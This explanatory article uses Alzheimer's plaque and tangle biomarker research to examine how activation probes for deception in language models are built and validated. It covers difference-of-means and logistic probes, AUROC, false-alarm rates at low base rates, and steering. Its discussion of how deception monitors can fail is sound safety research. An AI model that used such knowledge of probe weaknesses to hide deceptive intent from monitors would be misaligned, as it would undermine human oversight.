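# What Alzheimer's plaques and tangles teach about validating AI interpretability probes

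## What are plaques, tangles, surrogate endpoints and activation probes?

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia. Two kinds of protein deposit define it: amyloid plaques, which lie between brain cells, and neurofibrillary tangles, which form inside nerve cells. Plaques usually appear first, but the amount of plaque usually matches the decline in a patient's memory and thinking less closely than the amount of tangles does. Researchers who want an early sign of the disease, or a quick way to tell whether a drug works, must therefore decide which deposit to measure and how much to infer from it. AI developers face a similar choice. They can record the internal state of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and use it to compute a score for a property such as deception, hoping to detect harmful behaviour before it appears. They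 can compute many such scores, and the one that changes earliest may not be the one that best matches what the model later does.

### The two lesions

An amyloid plaque is a deposit of amyloid-beta, a fragment about 40 amino acids long that enzymes cut from a larger protein. When the brain makes amyloid-beta faster than it clears it, the fragments fold into sheets, stick together and collect outside the cells. *The neuropathological diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (DeTure and Dickson, 2019) describes two common forms. Diffuse plaques are loose and take up amyloid dyes only weakly. Dense-core plaques have a compact centre, and some also contain swollen, damaged branches of nearby nerve cells. Pathologists call plaques with these damaged branches neuritic plaques, and think they are more closely linked to the death of neurons than diffuse plaques are. The amount of plaque measured in a brain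 can therefore depend on which plaques the pathologist counts.

Tangles are made of tau, a protein that in healthy neurons binds to and stabilizes microtubules, the cell's internal scaffolding. In Alzheimer's disease, tau acquires too many phosphate groups, detaches from the microtubules and folds abnormally. It then builds up into twisted filaments that fill the cell body and push the nucleus aside. The neuron eventually dies, leaving the filaments behind as a "ghost tangle". Tau filaments also run through the neuron's fine branches, and these "neuropil threads" may hold more of the brain's abnormal tau than the tangles do.

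Both lesions spread through the brain in a fairly regular order, which pathologists use to grade a brain at autopsy. The Thal phase records how far plaques have spread. They reach the neocortex (the large outer sheet of the brain) in phase 1, the hippocampus and the older cortex around it in phase 2, deep structures such as the striatum in phase 3, the brainstem in phase 4 and the cerebellum in phase 5. The Braak stage does the same for tangles, which begin in a small strip of cortex on the inner side of the temporal lobe (stages I and II), spread through the hippocampus and other limbic regions, which support memory (III and IV), and only then reach much of the neocortex (V and VI). So early plaques and early tangles are mostly in different places. A third scale, the CERAD score (named after the Consortium to Establish a Registry for Alzheimer's Disease), grades the density of neuritic plaques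 in the neocortex and does not count diffuse ones.

Montine, Phelps and colleagues (2011), in *National Institute on Aging–Alzheimer's Association guidelines for the neuropathologic assessment*, combine the three into an "ABC" score:

| Score | A: Thal phase (plaques) | B: Braak stage (tangles) | C: CERAD score (neuritic plaques) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | I or II | sparse (about 1 to 5 per mm²) |
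| 2 | 3 | III or IV | moderate (about 6 to 20 per mm²) |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | V or VI | frequent (more than 20 per mm²) |

A lookup table then combines the three scores into an overall level of Alzheimer's change: none, low, intermediate or high. The level depends on both plaques and tangles. A brain with no amyloid is rated "none", however far its tangles have spread. If the plaque scores are at their maximum but tangles have spread no further than Braak stage II, the level is "low", which is not an adequate explanation of dementia under the guidelines.

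Montine and colleagues ask pathologists to report these lesions regardless of the person's mental state, because they can precede symptoms by years. They also note that older people can have tangles in the medial temporal lobe without significant plaques. "Plaques first" therefore describes the usual order in which the two lesions become widespread in the cortex, though some tangles may form before plaques.

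An autopsy gives only one measurement, after death, so researchers use positron emission tomography (PET) to follow living patients. They inject a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid, or a different one that binds to tau, wait for the unbound tracer to wash out, and map what remains. The usual measure is the signal in the region of interest divided by the signal in a reference region that should hold little of the protein, often part of the cerebellum. For amyloid, researchers commonly convert this ratio to centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average for people with typical mild Alzheimer's dementia. For tau, the pattern across regions matters as well as the total, because tangles start in one small area and spread.

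A PET scan and an autopsy score measure slightly different things. Amyloid tracers mark fibrillar amyloid, so loose, diffuse plaques can raise the Thal phase but may add little to the scan. The scan also covers regions that the standard autopsy scores leave out. Montine and colleagues list the precuneus and the cingulate cortex, both near the brain's midline, among the earliest sites to retain tracer, but the ABC score does not require pathologists to stain either for plaques.

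### How clinicians score decline

The Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) is one of two scales that recur in Alzheimer's research. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment): memory, orientation, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means greater impairment.

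The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short test scored out of 30, with higher scores being better. The patient gives the date and place, repeats three words and recalls them later, counts backwards by sevens, names objects, follows instructions and copies a drawing. Higher CDR-SB scores are worse, so a lesion that accompanies decline correlates positively with the CDR-SB and negatively with the MMSE.

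Neither scale identifies the cause of a patient's lost points, which may be strokes or another degenerative disease. Mixed disease is the norm. Of 1,153 patients with a pathological diagnosis of Alzheimer's in the Mayo Clinic's brain bank, DeTure and Dickson list only 243 with Alzheimer's pathology alone.

### What a biomarker can be used for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a shared glossary because researchers and regulators were using the same words for different things. This glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. The definition excludes how a person feels, functions or survives, which are clinical outcomes. An amyloid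 PET scan is therefore a biomarker, and CDR-SB is a way of assessing an outcome.

The glossary sorts biomarkers by the job someone wants them to do. These are the jobs that matter for plaques, tangles and probes, with the group's own examples:

| Type of biomarker | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Detect or confirm a disease that is present now | Sweat chloride for cystic fibrosis |
| Susceptibility or risk | Estimate the chance of a disease in someone who does not yet have it clinically | Variants of the *APOE* gene for Alzheimer's disease |
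| Prognostic | Estimate the chance of progression or some later event in someone who has the disease | Total kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease |
| Monitoring | Follow a disease or a treatment through repeated measurements | Amount of HIV genetic material in patients on antiretroviral drugs |
| Predictive | Identify people who will respond to a given treatment better or worse than similar people | *BRCA* mutations and one class of ovarian cancer drugs |
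| Pharmacodynamic | Show that a treatment has had a biological effect | Circulating B cells in patients taking a lupus drug that targets them |
| Surrogate endpoint | Replace the clinical outcome in a trial | Blood pressure in place of strokes, heart attacks and deaths |

An early indicator, meaning a measure that predicts an outcome nobody can yet observe, falls under two of these headings. Amyloid on a scan is a risk biomarker in a person who is still well, and a prognostic biomarker in a diagnosed patient if it forecasts how fast that patient will worsen. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group acknowledges that many researchers call both uses "prognostic".

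A pharmacodynamic biomarker is easily mistaken for a surrogate endpoint. If an antibody drug clears plaques, the scan shows that the drug reached its target and had an effect there. Showing that the patient will also decline more slowly requires separate evidence. US regulators grade surrogates by the strength of that evidence, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated. They can grant accelerated approval based on a reasonably likely surrogate, and they have then required further trials to confirm the benefit.

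Evidence that a biomarker works for one of these uses does not show that it works for another. For example, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists both high LDL cholesterol and low HDL cholesterol as signs that someone who has had a heart attack is at greater risk of a second. Lowering LDL is also a validated surrogate for preventing cardiovascular events, and regulators have approved statins on that basis. HDL has not been validated as a surrogate. The LessWrong essay *Qualification to regulators is what validation means to scientists* uses HDL as an example of a measure that is good for judging a person's risk of heart disease but bad for judging whether a treatment helps.

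Prognostic and predictive markers are also easy to confuse. A prognostic marker identifies patients with a better or worse outlook whatever the treatment, while a predictive marker identifies patients who benefit more from a particular treatment. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a marker survive five years on a new drug, against 50 of 100 without it. If the same numbers survive on the old drug, the marker is only prognostic, because the new drug is no better for either group. A predictive marker can also look useless because both groups do equally well on the new drug. If a control group shows that patients with the marker do much worse on the old drug, while the others do just as well on it, then only patients with the marker benefit from the new one. Data from patients on the new drug alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

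Each type of marker requires a different comparison to validate it. Researchers compare a diagnostic marker with the patient's present condition, while a prognostic marker needs follow-up over time. A predictive marker needs treated and untreated patients at each level of the marker, and a surrogate needs evidence on whether a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. This is why the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group ties validation to a "context of use", a statement of exactly how and why someone will use the measurement. The group also separates analytical validation, which establishes that a test such as a brain scan measures accurately and repeatably, from clinical validation, which establishes that the result identifies or predicts the condition or outcome of interest.

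### How researchers build and score an activation probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so a token's activation also depends on the text before it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a single score.

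Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a typical procedure to build probes for deception on this model. They placed each of 306 true statements in two conversations. The system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, describes an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. In both, a user asks for a fact, and the reply is the true statement without its last five words, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the two replies are identical, any difference between their activations must come from the system prompt.

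These data contain no lies. The researchers supply the reply themselves and assign the label "deceptive" based on what the prompt described, not on anything the model did. Following earlier work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Bajwa and Poesio hope that the difference within each pair captures something like an intent to finish the sentence deceptively.

Bajwa and Poesio next run every example through the model and save the activations for the reply's tokens only. They leave out the system prompt because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe with access to it could reach a perfect score by spotting the word. To choose a layer, they try a simple probe at all 32, using only the training data, and keep the layer where it separates the two classes best, or the earliest such layer if several tie. For deception, that was layer 12.

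Fitting the probe means finding a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations that runs from honest to deceptive. The simplest method is the difference of means. With μ⁺ for the average activation of the deceptive examples and μ⁻ for that of the honest ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

and the score of a new activation x is the dot product θ · x: multiply each number in x by the matching number in θ and add up the results. Because every fact occurs in both classes, whatever belongs to the fact itself (Pluto, say) largely cancels in the subtraction.

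Logistic regression is the main alternative. It models the probability that an example is deceptive as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights then serve as the direction. Suppose two of the 4,096 coordinates differ between the classes by the same average amount, but one of them also varies a great deal within each class. The difference of means gives both the same weight. Logistic regression gives less to the noisy one, which usually makes for a better classifier. It can also overfit. With far more coordinates than training pairs, some flat boundary will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if someone shuffles the labels at random. Bajwa and Poesio therefore add a penalty on large weights and hold back a fifth of the facts for testing.

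Either method gives one score per token, but the question is about the whole reply. Researchers usually average the scores over the reply's tokens. Some instead use only the last token's score, or train a second component to learn how much weight each token should get.

Researchers summarise how well the scores separate the classes with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.0, the deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is 0.3 against 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

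The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To use the probe as an alarm, someone must also choose a threshold, and the share of alarms that are correct then depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is, as in medical screening. Suppose that at some threshold a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a million replies will produce 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct.

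The source of the test examples also matters. Held-back facts have the same format as the training facts, so a probe that has learned only to detect the wording of the system prompt would do well on them. Bajwa and Poesio instead base their conclusions on "out-of-distribution" tests, which use different kinds of material, such as role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

Researchers can also use a probe's direction for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that adding one unit moves the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. They then test separately whether steering changes the model's answer when asked if a transcript contains deception, and whether it makes the text the model writes more deceptive.

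## How closely do plaques and tangles track cognitive decline?

How much more closely tangles track cognitive decline than plaques do depends on which people researchers study and which part of the brain they examine. In at least one study, amyloid had the stronger correlation.

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other statistically accounts for. If tangles and MMSE scores have an r of −0.4, people with more tangles tend to score lower, but tangles account for only 16% of the variation in scores. Nearly all the correlations below are concurrent, meaning researchers measured the lesion and cognition at roughly the same time.

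### Evidence from autopsies

Nelson, Alafuzoff and colleagues (2012) reviewed decades of autopsy studies in *Correlation of Alzheimer Disease Neuropathologic Changes With Cognitive Status*. To compare the two lesions, they selected series with more than 40 people, a broad range of severity, a graded measure of cognition and an examination of both lesions in the neocortex. In these series, which came from at least 18 research centres, neocortical tangles generally correlated most strongly with cognition, followed by neuritic plaques and then diffuse plaques. One exception was a series of 131 people at the University of California, San Diego, in which tangles correlated best with impairment in late disease but neuritic plaques correlated better in early disease.

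Widespread neocortical tangles are very rare in people who die without dementia. Nelson and colleagues cite 11 studies covering 555 such people, of whom 12 had reached Braak stage V and three stage VI. Plaques, by contrast, are common in old people whether or not they have dementia.

Some influential studies are much smaller. Arriagada and colleagues (1992) counted both lesions in ten Alzheimer's patients. Nelson and colleagues call this work important, although it was too small for their comparison. Dementia was more severe in patients with more neocortical tangles, but severity had no detectable relationship with plaques. *Neurofibrillary tangles, amyloid, and memory in aging and mild cognitive impairment* (Guillozet, Weintraub and colleagues, 2003) examined eight people without dementia, five with normal cognition and three with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable problem that falls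 short of dementia. Their memory scores correlated with tangle density in the temporal lobe but not with plaque density.

Samples this small can detect only very strong correlations. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation, positive or negative, must reach about 0.63 with ten people and about 0.71 with eight. Either study would probably have missed a plaque correlation of 0.4. The studies are therefore better evidence that tangles track cognitive decline than that plaques don't.

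In *Clinicopathologic correlations in a large Alzheimer disease center autopsy cohort* (2007), Nelson's group at the University of Kentucky studied a far larger sample of 390 people who had taken repeated cognitive tests before death. More than 60% had another important brain disease. Among the rest, tangles and neuritic plaques both correlated strongly with the last MMSE score, tangles more so, and the correlations held even in people over 90. They were stronger for lesions in the neocortex than in evolutionarily older cortex such as the hippocampus. Almost everyone over 70 has some tangles in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, and nearly all Alzheimer's patients have extensive damage there, so the hippocampus is a poor place to distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

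In *Modeling the Association between 43 Different Clinical and Pathological Variables*, the Kentucky researchers estimated how much each kind of damage contributes when several occur together. They used data from 334 people and scaled most lesions from 0 to 1 by severity. For these lesions, the coefficient is the estimated difference in MMSE points between the bottom and top of the scale, with the other variables held constant. Neocortical tangles had a coefficient of −19.7, tangles in the medial temporal lobe −12.4, and neocortical neuritic plaques −6.6. Neocortical Lewy bodies, deposits of a different protein called alpha-synuclein, had a coefficient of −12.5, nearly twice that of the plaques. The final model did not include diffuse plaques. The neuritic plaque estimate loses statistical significance if the model allows the *APOE* gene to have different effects in the dementia-clinic patients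 and in the volunteers who enrolled while healthy.

A smaller study avoided much of the interference from other diseases by selecting its brains carefully. *Human microglial transitions at the Aβ–tau inflection point associate with divergent pathways* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight octogenarians who had dementia, eight who had substantial amyloid but no dementia, and eight healthy controls. It matched the groups for age, sex and *APOE* type. On the 0-to-3 "B" score for tangles, the dementia group averaged 2.9 and the amyloid-without-dementia group 2.1 (P = 0.04). Total plaque in the frontal cortex did not differ significantly between these two groups, though neuritic plaques were denser in the dementia group.

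Lu and colleagues chose both groups for having amyloid, so total plaque could not differ much between them. Their comparison shows that tangles can distinguish people with dementia from people without it when both have plenty of plaque. It can't show how well plaques would distinguish them in a more ordinary group of 80-year-olds, many of whom have little amyloid.

### Evidence from brain scans

PET scans remove the delay between the test and the autopsy, and they let researchers include many more healthy people. In *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset*, Hoagey, McKay and colleagues (2025) compared scans with a composite cognitive score in a St. Louis cohort, about two-thirds of whom had never shown impairment. After adjustment for age, sex, education and *APOE*, the cognitive score correlated at −0.33 with amyloid (1,293 people) and −0.40 with tau (684 people). The 95% confidence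 intervals overlap (−0.38 to −0.29 for amyloid and −0.47 to −0.34 for tau), so tau tracked cognition at best modestly better than amyloid in this mostly healthy cohort.

Hoagey and colleagues also estimated the average scan result at each level of the global Clinical Dementia Rating, an overall grade on which 0 means no impairment, 0.5 very mild, 1 mild and 2 moderate:

| Clinical Dementia Rating | Amyloid (centiloids) | Tau (signal ratio) |
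|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 37.3 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 74.1 | 3.01 |

Tau rises by a similar amount at each step. Amyloid seems to flatten at the end, but very few people had a rating of 2, and the standard error of that last amyloid figure is 31.9 centiloids. Part of the earlier rise in amyloid probably comes from a growing share of people who have amyloid at all, so it doesn't show that each patient's amyloid keeps climbing as symptoms worsen. *CenTauR correlation with amyloid, atrophy and cognition across the Alzheimer's Disease spectrum* (Rowe, Feizpour and colleagues, 2026) studied an Australian cohort of 924 and found raised amyloid in about 34% of unimpaired people, 69% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 85% of those with clinical Alzheimer's disease.

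In the Australian cohort, the main correlates of worse cognition also depended on the stage of disease. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, they included amyloid, tau and hippocampal volume. Among those with clinical Alzheimer's disease, they still included tau and hippocampal volume but not amyloid. Rowe and colleagues found no correlation between amyloid and cognitive decline in people without tau. They also found that tau confined to the medial temporal lobe affected only memory for events, while tau in the neocortex was associated with worse cognition in general.

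*A systematic comparison of ATN biomarkers for monitoring longitudinal cognitive changes* compared changes over time in the same people and found that those whose tau signal changed faster also declined faster. In one large cohort, changes in amyloid had no detectable relationship with changes in either the MMSE or CDR-SB. The same was true for the MMSE in a second cohort.

### Why the plaque correlation can be low

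One likely reason is that plaques level off early. Nelson and colleagues point out that the brain may clear some plaques during life, so the total can stop rising, or rise more slowly, while the patient keeps getting worse. *Neuropathological Indexes of Alzheimer's Disease in Demented and Nondemented Persons* describes this pattern in people who died at 80 or older. Those with Alzheimer's had many neocortical plaques and the controls had very few, but among the patients, the severity of dementia was related to tangle density and not to plaque density.

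Levelling off also narrows the range of plaque scores in any sample made up mostly of patients, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. Suppose the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. If r is the correlation in the full sample, and a subgroup's spread on the measure is u times the full spread, the correlation in the subgroup is

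r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.58 and a quarter of the original spread, r′ is only about 0.18. In a real example from Nelson and colleagues, the phase of amyloid spread had a correlation of 0.58 with the Clinical Dementia Rating across 202 people, from healthy controls to patients with Alzheimer's dementia. Among the Alzheimer's cases alone, the correlation was 0.09, because almost all had reached the last phases.

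Tau's correlation with cognition can also be weak when a sample covers only the healthy end of the scale. In *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Quantification of Flortaucipir PET for Detecting Tau Pathology*, researchers scanned 666 people and found correlations between tau and MMSE scores of at least 0.42 in absolute value in every region they examined. Among people with no impairment, none was larger than 0.08. *Associations of cerebral amyloid beta and tau with cognition from midlife* also reports weak associations for both proteins. The coefficient for global cognition was 0.01 for amyloid and −0.13 for tau in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and the tau result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A low correlation in either kind of sample is weak evidence about whether the protein matters over the whole course of the disease.

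If diffuse plaques do little harm and neuritic plaques do more, counting them together will also blur the relationship between plaques and cognitive decline. In a well-known 1968 study, British researchers used a silver stain that could not distinguish the two kinds. They still found a reasonable correlation between plaques and dementia, partly because their sample had many people at the two extremes. Later researchers who counted neuritic plaques separately found stronger correlations for them than for diffuse plaques. But neuritic plaques usually contain tau in the damaged nerve branches around them, so the stronger correlations may partly reflect tau rather than amyloid.

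Other brain diseases weaken the correlation by lowering test scores independently of plaques and tangles. Suppose a lesion accounts for half the variation in scores, which means a correlation of about 0.71. If strokes and other diseases then double the total variation, the lesion accounts for only a quarter of it and the correlation falls to 0.5. Small samples can be even more misleading. Nelson and colleagues recount a 1987 study of 58 people with dementia and Alzheimer's changes, in which 18 had no neocortical tangles but were about as impaired as the other 40, so plaques alone seemed to have caused their dementia. Later researchers found that most such "plaque-only" cases also had Lewy bodies, which pathologists in 1987 could not detect well.

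The last reason is the delay between the final cognitive test and death. In the Kentucky sample of 334, people took their final MMSE an average of 1.09 years before death. For the dementia-clinic patients the average was 1.55 years, and their scores could have fallen considerably in that time. When the researchers subtracted 2.5 points per year of delay from scores below 28, the results were broadly similar.

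Other diseases and the delay between cognitive testing and autopsy weaken the correlations of both plaques and tangles with cognitive decline, so they don't explain why the plaque correlation is usually weaker. If anything, the delay should weaken the tangle correlation more, because tangles keep accumulating late in the disease. The early plateau in plaques and the pooling of plaque types better explain the gap.

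### A study in which amyloid did better

Walker, McAleese and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative neuropathology*, found the opposite ranking. They took 40 small cores of tissue from 15 regions of each brain, stained them for each protein and used a computer to measure the percentage of the area stained. Among Alzheimer's patients and controls, amyloid in the frontal cortex correlated with MMSE scores at about −0.68 (the minus sign is missing in print, but the text describes the correlation as negative). Tau in the entorhinal cortex correlated at −0.42.

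The tau figure comes from 37 people and the amyloid figure from about 38, judging from the regression statistics. With samples that small, the rough 95% confidence intervals, ignoring signs, are 0.44 to 0.82 for amyloid and 0.10 to 0.66 for tau. They overlap considerably, so the reversal could be partly due to chance.

The sample also favoured amyloid. Walker and colleagues studied 36 Alzheimer's patients, 31 of them at Braak stage VI, and 40 controls, nearly all at stage III or below. The average MMSE score was about 8 for the patients and about 26 for the controls. With so few people in between, a measure can correlate strongly just by separating the two groups, and plaques do that well even if they can't rank the patients by severity.

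The MMSE comparison used tau in the entorhinal cortex, which put tau at a disadvantage. Tangles start in and around this region, so many older people without dementia have some there. Among brains at the highest Braak stage, stained tau covered anywhere from 0.4% to 71% of the entorhinal tissue. Some of the low values may come from neurons that died and left no countable tangle. Nelson and colleagues consider this possible, though studies disagree about how often it happens. In the frontal cortex, by contrast, tau covered an average of 0.07% of the tissue at Braak stages I and II, 0.10% at stages III and IV, and 12.3% at stages V and VI, across all the brains in the study, including those with Lewy body disease. A measure of frontal tau would probably have separated the patients from the controls very well.

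Giannakopoulos, Herrmann and colleagues (2003), in *Tangle and neuron numbers, but not amyloid load, predict cognitive status*, measured both lesions in both places. They studied 22 elderly people and used stereology, a sampling method that estimates the total number of tangles in a region instead of their density on a slide. The table gives the share of variation in MMSE scores that each measure accounted for in a linear regression:

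| Measure | Giannakopoulos and colleagues | Walker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tangles or tau, entorhinal cortex | 87.8% | 11.6% |
| Tangles or tau, frontal cortex | 87% | — |
| Amyloid, entorhinal cortex | 58.5% | — |
| Amyloid, frontal cortex | no significant share | 41.3% |

The two studies' results differ sharply even for the same protein in the same region, so none of these numbers should be treated as a fixed property of plaques or tangles. One study counted tangles across a whole region, the other measured stain in a few small cores, and both samples were small. Walker and colleagues' result shows that amyloid can have a strong concurrent correlation when a sample runs from healthy people to severe cases. But they compared frontal amyloid with entorhinal tau, so it doesn't show that amyloid is the better measure at any one site.

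### Bystander or contributor?

Some researchers have concluded from the weak correlations that plaques are a bystander, a by-product of ageing that does little or no damage. Others have suggested that plaques and tangles may even protect the brain. The bystander view rests on real observations. Besides the eight octogenarians with amyloid and no dementia, Lu and colleagues studied 20 centenarians who all had many plaques and had been cognitively intact when they enrolled. Their MMSE scores near death still averaged 22.4. In most samples of patients, those with more plaque are not noticeably worse off.

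Nelson and colleagues argue that plaques and tangles both contribute to cognitive decline. They expect to find many people with plaques and no dementia, because the lesions build up for more than a decade before symptoms appear. About 15% of people who die at 79 have a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 30% to 40% of 95-year-olds. For the rate at 95 to be that high, perhaps 30% to 40% of people who die at 79 must already have significant Alzheimer's changes, and large autopsy series have found about that many.

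Widespread neocortical tangles hardly ever occur without plaques, except in other tau diseases. In a national US dataset of about 2,900 autopsies, 1,836 brains had reached Braak stage V or VI, and only three of those had no neuritic plaques. Perhaps plaques help start or spread the tangles, and the tangles cause most of the direct damage. Nelson and colleagues compare plaques to high cholesterol, which helps cause heart attacks even though many people live with it for years without having one.

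This account predicts a low correlation between plaques and impairment. In a simple linear chain, where plaques affect cognition only through tangles, that correlation is the plaque-tangle correlation multiplied by the tangle-impairment correlation. If those are 0.6 and 0.7, plaques and impairment have a correlation of only 0.42. Once researchers hold tangles constant, plaques no longer predict impairment, even though they started the process. Consistent with this, Giannakopoulos and colleagues found that amyloid had no predictive value beyond its relationship with tangles. But the result would be the same if plaques merely tended to accompany tangles without causing them. The small plaque coefficient in the Kentucky regression, which also held tangles constant, is ambiguous in the same way.

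Genetics gives better grounds for choosing between the two accounts. Down syndrome, the main risk variant of *APOE* and the mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's disease all increase amyloid deposits in experiments. Mutations in the tau gene can cause dementia with tangles, but usually without neuritic plaques. We would expect this pattern if amyloid promotes tangles and not the other way round, and it makes it hard to argue that amyloid is only a bystander. How much harm plaques do directly remains uncertain. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that autopsies can't settle this, and trials of drugs that remove plaques are a more direct test.

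### Synapse loss

The density of synapses, the connections between neurons, may track symptoms more closely than either plaques or tangles. *Physical basis of cognitive alterations in Alzheimer's disease* (1991) measured it in 15 Alzheimer's patients and nine people with normal brains. Plaques and tangles correlated only weakly with scores on three cognitive tests, while synapse density correlated very strongly. A model that combined synapse density in two regions with plaque counts in one reached a correlation of 0.96 with a dementia scale, and plaques contributed about a quarter of that strength. The researchers chose these predictors from a longer list using the same 24 people, so 0.96 is probably too high.

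Newer PET tracers bind to SV2A, a protein found in nearly all synapses, which lets researchers estimate synapse density in living patients. *Cerebrospinal fluid and brain positron emission tomography measures of synaptic vesicle glycoprotein* cites a strong correlation between this signal and cognitive performance in people with Alzheimer's disease. Results from brain tissue are less consistent. According to the review *SV2A PET imaging in human neurodegenerative diseases*, one group found no difference in frontal tracer binding between Alzheimer's brains and brains from people without dementia. Another found less binding in one frontal region but not in the parietal, temporal or occipital cortex. The review still calls synapse loss the generally accepted best correlate of cognitive decline.

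Synapse loss closely matches symptoms, but it isn't a good way to identify Alzheimer's disease, because a low synapse count alone isn't enough to determine what destroyed the synapses. Nelson and colleagues list synapse loss among the changes that may impair cognition but do not define the disease.

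## Can a measure that correlates weakly with present impairment give early warning?

A measure that correlates weakly with present impairment can give early warning if it changes early and then levels off, as plaques seem to. An invented disease with five stages illustrates this, with each score running from 0 to 100.

| Stage | Plaque | Tangle | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
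| 2 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With one person at each stage, the correlation between a lesion x and impairment y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns. For plaque this gives 4,320 / √(7,520 × 7,520), or 0.57. For tangles it gives 7,080 / √(6,920 × 7,520), or 0.98.

Tangles are a better measure than plaque of how impaired a patient is. From stage 2 onwards, plaque stays at 100 while impairment climbs from 20 to 100, so a doctor cannot use a plaque score to tell which of these patients is more impaired. Tangles rise in step with impairment over the same stages.

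But suppose the doctor wants to know whether a healthy person is at stage 0 or stage 1, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The true plaque scores for the two stages are 80 points apart, so a cutoff of 40 misclassifies less than 0.5% of people. The true tangle scores are only 10 points apart, and even the best cutoff, 5, misclassifies about 37%. The AUROC is nearly 1 for plaque and about 0.68 for tangles, so only plaque gives a usable warning before any impairment.

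The correlations could not have shown this, because everyone at stages 0 and 1 has an impairment of zero. A measure can't correlate with something that doesn't vary, so the correlation with present impairment is undefined among the people who need the warning. Correlating each lesion with impairment one stage later doesn't solve the problem, because the sample still includes people who are already ill, and they dominate the result. Over the four stages that have a next stage, the plaque correlation rises from 0.59 to 0.79, but the tangle correlation is above 0.99.

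Plaque's advantage also depends on how precisely each lesion can be measured. A tangle test with an error of 2 points instead of 15 would separate stages 0 and 1 nearly as well as plaque does. Which lesion "comes first" in practice therefore depends partly on which one researchers can detect first.

### Why a weak correlation is not evidence of an early sign

A weak correlation is compatible with a measure being an early indicator, but we would also expect one from a measure that has nothing to do with the disease. With only five readings, a column of random numbers will correlate with impairment at 0.57 or more, in either direction, about 31% of the time. In a large sample, the correlation between random numbers and impairment will be close to zero.

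Suppose researchers have 100 candidate measures, of which 10 are real early indicators and 90 are noise. Five of the real indicators and all 90 of the noise measures correlate weakly with present impairment, so only five of the 95 weakly correlated measures are real. Learning that a measure correlates weakly therefore lowers the chance that it is an early indicator from 10% to about 5%. Weak correlation is evidence against a measure, and pointing out that plaques also correlate weakly does not defend it.

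The case for an early indicator has to rest on other evidence:

- It changes before the outcome does.
- Among people who do not yet have the outcome, it predicts who will develop it.
- It improves on predictions from what is already known, such as age.
- It gives enough notice to be useful.

Random numbers fail the second condition. Grey hair would probably pass the first two, since it usually appears before dementia and people who have it are at greater risk. It would fail the third, because it adds little to a doctor's prediction of dementia once the doctor knows the person's age.

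### Do plaques come first?

Jack, Knopman and colleagues (2010), in *Hypothetical model of dynamic biomarkers of the Alzheimer's pathological cascade*, proposed an order in which the main biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease change. In their model, each biomarker follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Amyloid measures change first, as the PET signal rises and amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid falls. Signs of damage to neurons follow, with more tau in the spinal fluid, lower glucose use on a PET scan and finally shrinkage on MRI. By the time symptoms appear, amyloid has nearly levelled off.

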